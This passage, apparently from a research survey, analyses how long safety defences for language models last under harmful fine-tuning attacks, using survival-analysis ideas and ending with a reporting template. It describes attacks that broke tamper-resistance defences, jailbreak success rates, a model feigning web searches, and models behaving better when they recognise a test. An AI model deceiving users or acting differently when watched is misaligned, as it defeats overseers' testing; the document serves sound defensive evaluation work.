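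According to Qi and colleagues, the defence's developers originally claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks for 1,000 steps, with five seeds each. The developers had reported accuracy near 25% on biology questions after two of these attacks and about 45% after the third. Some of the new runs gave similar results, but for every attack at least one of the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score, so a single run could make the defence look either intact or broken.

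Changing the training software or the learning rate schedule also made attacks succeed more consistently. The first released TAR model scored at the level of guessing when tested in the standard format, but above 45% when testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. This failure required no fine-tuning, so it is left-censored at zero when durability is measured in training steps. A later release fixed the problem but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

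The developers' average over 28 attacks hid another weakness. The two attacks that updated only a small added set of weights largely broke the defence. They made up 7% of the average, but a real attacker could use only those attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues then found that a fault in the Hugging Face data-loading software had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one, so their tests had reused data orderings from the model's training. After correcting this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five orderings. The model's prediction error on hazardous text stayed high for 500 steps in all five runs, then varied much more between runs. In their final version, they use 500-step attacks by default and claim resistance to hundreds of steps. The defended model's accuracy on biology questions averaged 35.2% across 26 different attacks, compared with 28.1% before the attacks and 70.5%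 for the undefended model.

The five repeated runs come closest to showing a delay followed by a rise. A second experiment also suggests this pattern. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks used in training from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64, error stayed high for longer during a real attack each time. The protection lasted far beyond 64 steps, so it does not simply end where the simulation does. Both experiments measured prediction error, which can also stay high because the model is damaged.

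Qi and colleagues found very large updates at the start of some attacks on TAR and suggest that these may break the model. In *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), the TAR model answered hazardous biology questions wrongly about 92% of the time on average during attacks. Guessing would produce wrong answers only 75% of the time, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its average capability score, 0.144, was also below the level of guessing. A tester needs to record such damaged runs as competing events before judging the hazard.

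TAR also offers little evidence about refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues built a separate version to protect refusals and tested it with five fine-tuning attacks. After these attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The defence lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 even before any attack.

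### Training budgets are censoring times

"Resists 5,000 steps" means that the testers saw no failure before they stopped at step 5,000. The failure time is right-censored at that step, and the result covers only the attacks they tried. Qi and colleagues compare this with the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

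The conflicting figures in the review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, can both be correct. The thousands of steps that developers claim are censoring times, meaning that the defence had not yet failed when the developers stopped their own attacks. The several hundred steps that outside testers found are how long a defence lasted under the most effective attack they could find.

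Searching over more attacks can produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose that failure times under different attack settings are independent, with a constant hazard and a median of 5,000 steps. The earliest failure among ten such runs would have a median of 500 steps, but running all ten to step 500 would still take 5,000 steps in total. Testers should therefore report the steps spent on all runs as well as the length of the successful one. Real attack settings are neither independent nor equally strong, so these figures are only an illustration.

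O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models against much more fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents about hazardous biology from the pretraining data so that the models never learned the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted these attacks far better than models with defences added after pretraining.

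Their appendix lists the largest training budgets in ten earlier studies of attacks meant to recover hazardous biology knowledge. They range from 8 to 3,000 steps, with a median of about 450. For TAR, the listed maximum is 500 steps, a tenth of the number originally claimed. These budgets measure how long researchers trained, not when the safeguards failed, so a budget is a right-censoring time if the safeguard held to the end and a left-censoring time if the only test found it broken.

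Ranking these studies by number of steps is also misleading, because the number of examples per step varied. The 3,000-step study, by Łucki and colleagues, used one example per step, so it processed at most 3,000 examples. TAR's developers trained for up to 500 steps with as many as 128 examples per step, or up to 64,000 examples. *Deep Ignorance* reached 160,000 examples.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the public collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to build. The number of distinct examples may therefore be a better measure than the number of steps of how long safety training lasts under this kind of attack.

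The result comes from only four attack runs, and no defence held when the testers combined fine-tuning with documents that contained the answers. It also concerns knowledge, which a model has to learn from particular texts. Refusal is a different kind of behaviour, so the 10,000 steps are not an estimate of how long refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from the pretraining data. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, these models complied with harmful requests only slightly less often than unfiltered ones.

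### Which hazard shapes the results support

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. Safety and capability did not decline steadily, and sometimes recovered for a while. With only 100 questions per test, chance may explain some of these recoveries.

Each run's score is the area under the curve of safety multiplied by capability at every checkpoint. The score resembles a restricted mean survival time, but it doesn't give a failure time, and small differences between scores mean little. The best defended model scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316, but changing the batch size moved the Llama model's score by 0.022.

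None of these studies estimated a hazard, so the classifications below are interpretations of their results.

| Result | Apparent hazard | Data needed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Most defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues | Undetermined | Several seeds, with each prompt's result at every checkpoint |
| VAA on Zephyr | Undetermined, since harmfulness never passed 0.069 | New seeds and longer runs at a constant learning rate |
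| VAA on Qwen3 and CTRAP on Zephyr | Undetermined | A capability limit chosen in advance, and repeated runs that record collapse and safety loss separately |
| TAR, repeated by Tamirisa and colleagues | Possibly rising after step 500 | More runs, with tests of knowledge and capability at each checkpoint |
| RepNoise and TAR, retested by Qi and colleagues | Undetermined, since the accuracy and harmfulness scores come from the end of each run | Tests during the attacks |
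| Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | Undetermined, since the models held | Runs long enough to produce failures |
| Eleven models in *TamperTest* | Undetermined | More questions per test and several seeds |

The shape of the hazard is also unknown for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose refusal collapsed much faster, within six steps of harmful fine-tuning. Determining it would require testing the model after every step.

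No result in the table clearly supports a constant or a falling hazard. One result suggests a rising hazard, but it comes from five runs and uses a measure that can't distinguish a loss of safety from general damage to the model. The quartic law doesn't apply here because it requires the first updates to miss the directions that matter for safety, and harmful examples push against refusals from the first effective update.

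A moderately sized experiment could settle the matter for one defence. The tester would train defended and undefended copies of the same model with the same set of seeds, and space the checkpoints evenly along the running sum of the learning rate. In the constructed example at the start of this section, ten defended runs would be enough to recognise the delay, because if the defence only halved the hazard, the chance of all ten getting through the first 200 steps without a failure would be less than 1%.

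## Stating how long safety will last when few failures were seen

When safety training is strong, most tests end before anything fails. Testers can still learn something about the risk, but seeing no failures rules out less than it appears to.

### What a clean test rules out

If each trial fails independently with probability p, then n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

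(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in their literature to 1975. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%.

At that rate, 10,000 uses would produce about 100 failures. A developer needs about 30,000 clean trials to rule out more than one expected failure in 10,000 uses, and about 584,000 to rule out more than a 5% chance of any failure. The second target takes more trials because the failure rate must be below roughly five in a million.

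Each failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate. In n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so two failures in 300 trials give a bound of 2.1%.

Insisting on zero failures also rejects many good models. The exact formula requires 299 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a process with a true rate of 0.5% would pass such a test only 22% of the time. Testers who start again after every failure will instead accept bad models, since even a model that fails 2% of the time will eventually produce 299 clean trials in a row.

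The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred harmless replies to one request give a bound on the failure rate for that request, while one harmless reply to each of 300 randomly chosen requests gives a bound on the average rate across requests of that kind. The bound also depends on how many harmful replies the judge catches. If it catches only 90% of them, 300 clean verdicts give a bound of 1.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

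For fine-tuning, each trial is a whole run. If ten runs all stay safe for 1,000 steps, the tester can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of such runs would do so. With one safe run, that lower bound drops to 5%.

If the hazard is constant, 100 clean runs of 100 steps give the same upper bound as ten clean runs of 1,000 steps, about 0.03% per step. But if the hazard might rise, the 100-step runs provide no evidence about step 500.

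### When developers fix failures as they find them

Developers often fix each failure they find and continue testing. They then need to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimator estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimated chance is 0.5%.

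A confidence bound designed for a fixed number of sessions becomes unreliable if the developer recalculates it after each session and stops testing when the bound looks good. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that stays reliable when used this way.

In their method, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than some rate u. In the simplest version, a session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + u, and a session with one multiplies it by u. If the true rate stays at u or above, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 at any point therefore rules out a rate that stays at u or above, with 95% confidence. For u = 1%, this takes 302 sessions without a new kind of failure, almost the same number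 as under the rule of three.

The full method averages over smaller bets, so that one new failure doesn't ruin the gambler. It also averages over different starting times, because the chance of seeing a new kind of failure falls as testing reveals more kinds. On records of coding agents at work, Li, Hays and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than with a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated checks. They also extend the method to handle imperfect judges and known differences between test tasks and real ones.

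### A lower bound for each prompt

Some prompts are much riskier than others, so a developer may want a separate bound for each. Davidov and colleagues calculate how many replies a prompt will probably survive. For a target of 90%, the bound L must satisfy

Pr(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 0.9,

where X is a new prompt and T is the number of its first unsafe reply.

They first split their prompts at random into one set to train a prediction model and another to calibrate it. The model estimates the quantiles of T from a prompt's text. If each reply to a prompt has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the prompt's 10% quantile is ln 0.9 / ln 0.999, which rounds up to 106 replies. If the predictions were perfect, the 10% quantile would be the bound.

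Calibration corrects for imperfect predictions. For each quantile level, such as 5% or 10%, the tester estimates the miss rate, which is how often prompts in the calibration set fail before the predicted number of replies. The tester then uses the highest level for which the miss rate is no more than 10% at that level and every lower one. If the predictions are too optimistic, the tester might have to use the 4% quantile to get a 90% bound.

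A prompt can be checked this way only if its budget is at least as long as the prediction. To correct for this censoring, each prompt with a long enough budget gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of receiving one. Suppose a calibration set has 200 prompts with short predictions, all of which receive enough budget, and 800 with long predictions, of which a random quarter do. If 40 of the first 200 and five of the other 200 fail too early, the estimated miss rate is

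(40 × 1 + 5 × 4) / 1,000 = 6%.

Without weights, the estimate would be 45 out of 400, or 11%, and the tester would wrongly reject this level.

### Assigning the budget before testing

Davidov and colleagues give each selected prompt just enough replies to check its prediction, up to a fixed cap, and give the others none. They choose the selection probabilities that minimize the average weight within the total budget of replies. Unless a prompt is certain to be selected, its chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replies it needs, so a prompt that needs 400 is half as likely to be selected as one that needs 100.

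These budgets may depend on the prompt but not on the replies to it. A tester can stop at the first unsafe reply, because that reveals the failure time. But if the tester abandons a prompt early because the replies have been safe, the censoring becomes informative. The weights reflect only the planned probabilities, so they can't correct for this, and the bounds could be too short or too long.

The formal guarantee allows for chance in the calibration data. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of new prompts that meet their bounds is at least

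90% − √((2γ² + 5) / n × ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and 95% confidence, the subtraction is 4.4 percentage points, which leaves 85.6%. With a largest weight of 10, only about 72% remains. The cap on budgets keeps the weights small, but it also limits how long the bounds can be.

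### The test on Llama 3.2

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, generated about 30 million completions, and an automated classifier labelled each as toxic or not. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of new prompts should meet their bounds.

The method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little between repeated runs. Coverage for the uncalibrated predictions was above 90%, so their bounds were shorter than necessary. Assigning random budgets without regard to the prompt gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

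The average bound grew with the budget. Under the study's settings, no bound could exceed twice the average budget per prompt, so the ceiling was 20 replies for a budget of ten and 2,400 for a budget of 1,200. Calibration with the largest budget took 1.8 hours on four graphics processors. Testers should report the size of their bounds as well as their coverage, because a bound of one reply is always valid but not useful.

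### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies to new prompts from the same source, given to the same model and scored by the same judge. It holds on average over all prompts, so a developer can't assume that 90% of the prompts with the longest bounds will meet those bounds. The failures could be concentrated in that group.

If users start asking different kinds of questions, the guarantee no longer holds. Fine-tuning also invalidates it, even if the prompts stay the same, because the calibration data came from the model with its old weights. The developer would have to sample new replies and recalibrate.

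The mathematics allows replies to the same prompt to depend on one another, so the bounds can cover an attacker who learns from each refusal, provided the calibration used the same attack procedure. They may not hold for a new attacker with a better method, who can break prompts sooner. The toxicity test treated the classifier's labels as the truth, so its 90% refers to replies the classifier flagged, which may differ from those people would call toxic.

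### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Another approach forecasts failures from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test query produces a given bad output, even if it never does so in the test. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extending the line predicts how likely the riskiest query in a much larger set is to produce the bad output.

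Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Between these points, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. The line multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again for each further tenfold step in rarity. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 0.56%, and one in 100,000 at least 2.1%.

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer, usually one fixed answer, to any query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

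The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't measure what happens when users or attackers change.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found larger problems with real user prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the researchers forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was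 only about eight times as large.

They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the highest scores continue along a straight line, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about 100. A forecast from the ordinary prompts can't correct for this if their scores carry no information about the dangerous ones. Random variation in the highest scores usually pushes the forecast up, which can hide part of the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks.

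Estimating the probability that a query gets a harmful reply takes a lot of compute when such replies are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

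Because each request gets so many replies, even rare false flags could explain some of these cases. But if the judge errs equally often on both models, false flags can explain at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that harmless rewording can change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

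### Checking forecasts against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's replies with the rates in actual use.

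Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of dishonesty in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better on rates that changed substantially.

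Using real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. A detector model classified 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a bound calculated from zero failures on that test won't hold in use.

Rates also changed within a single release, often more than between successive models, though OpenAI's updates during that time may explain some of the change. A rate measured at launch can therefore go out of date before the next model is released.

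Even a very large simulation can miss the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. If no failures appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per million, which is 30 times the true rate.

### Three futures from the same test

Most of these forecasts are for a larger number of queries. A forecast for a longer time also depends on how the hazard changes over time. Suppose a tester fine-tunes 100 copies of a model for 100 steps at a constant learning rate. Two copies lose their safety in the first 50 steps and three more in the next 50.

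Three Weibull models can match the 5% failure rate at step 100, with a constant hazard (k = 1), a rising one (k = 2) and a falling one (k = 0.5). Given five failures, the chance of this exact split between the two halves is 31%, 27% and 12%, respectively, so the data can't rule out any of them. The cumulative hazard at step 100 is −ln 0.95, and at ten times the test length it is 10^k times as large:

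S(1,000) = 0.95^(10^k).

| Step | Failed, falling hazard | Failed, constant hazard | Failed, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 200 | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| 500 | 11% | 23% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 40% | 99% |

Even if we knew the hazard was constant, the range of possible failure rates would still be wide. Five failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 1.6% to 11.3% by step 100, which implies 15% to 70% by step 1,000.

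Medical researchers face the same difficulty when estimating lifetime benefits from short trials. In simulations, *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* found that typical tr
 lengths could be too short for reliable extrapolation, even when the fitted model had the correct form. *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* describes a leukaemia trial with 1.5 years of data. The two best models fitted almost equally well, but the predicted survival varied substantially with the choice of model. The researchers turned to clinical experts for more information. Safety testers have less experience to draw on, so they should show results for several hazard shapes whenever they publish a forecast beyond the test.

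### A reporting template

The template below uses the test of 100 runs as its example, with invented details where needed.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The quantity that measures time, and the settings that affect it | Optimizer steps, 16 examples each, constant learning rate |
| Unit | What can fail, how many there are and how the tester chose them | 100 fine-tuning runs of one model on one dataset, each with its own seed |
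| Failure event | The exact rule, including any threshold | First checkpoint at which the model refuses fewer than 80% of 1,000 harmful requests |
| Judge error | Sensitivity and specificity against human labels | 94% and 99%, from 500 labelled replies |
| Numbers at risk | Units still under observation and not yet failed | 100 at the start, 98 after step 50, 95 after step 100 |
| Censoring | How many failure times are incomplete, and why | 95 runs reached the planned limit without failing; checkpoints were ten steps apart |
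| Other endings | Events that prevented a safety failure | No run lost more than 10% of its capability score |
| Model fit | The hazard shapes tried, and how well the data separate them | Constant, rising and falling hazards all fit |
| Longest supported time | The last time with enough units still under observation | Step 100, with 95% of runs still safe (95% interval 89% to 98%) |

If all units have the same budget, the data can support claims up to the end of the test. If many units leave early, it is better to set a minimum number at risk in advance and end the curve when fewer remain. In the example, the developer can state that 89% to 98% of such runs would stay safe for 100 steps. A claim about 1,000 steps requires longer runs or a forecast that gives the full range, from 15% to 99% of runs failing.
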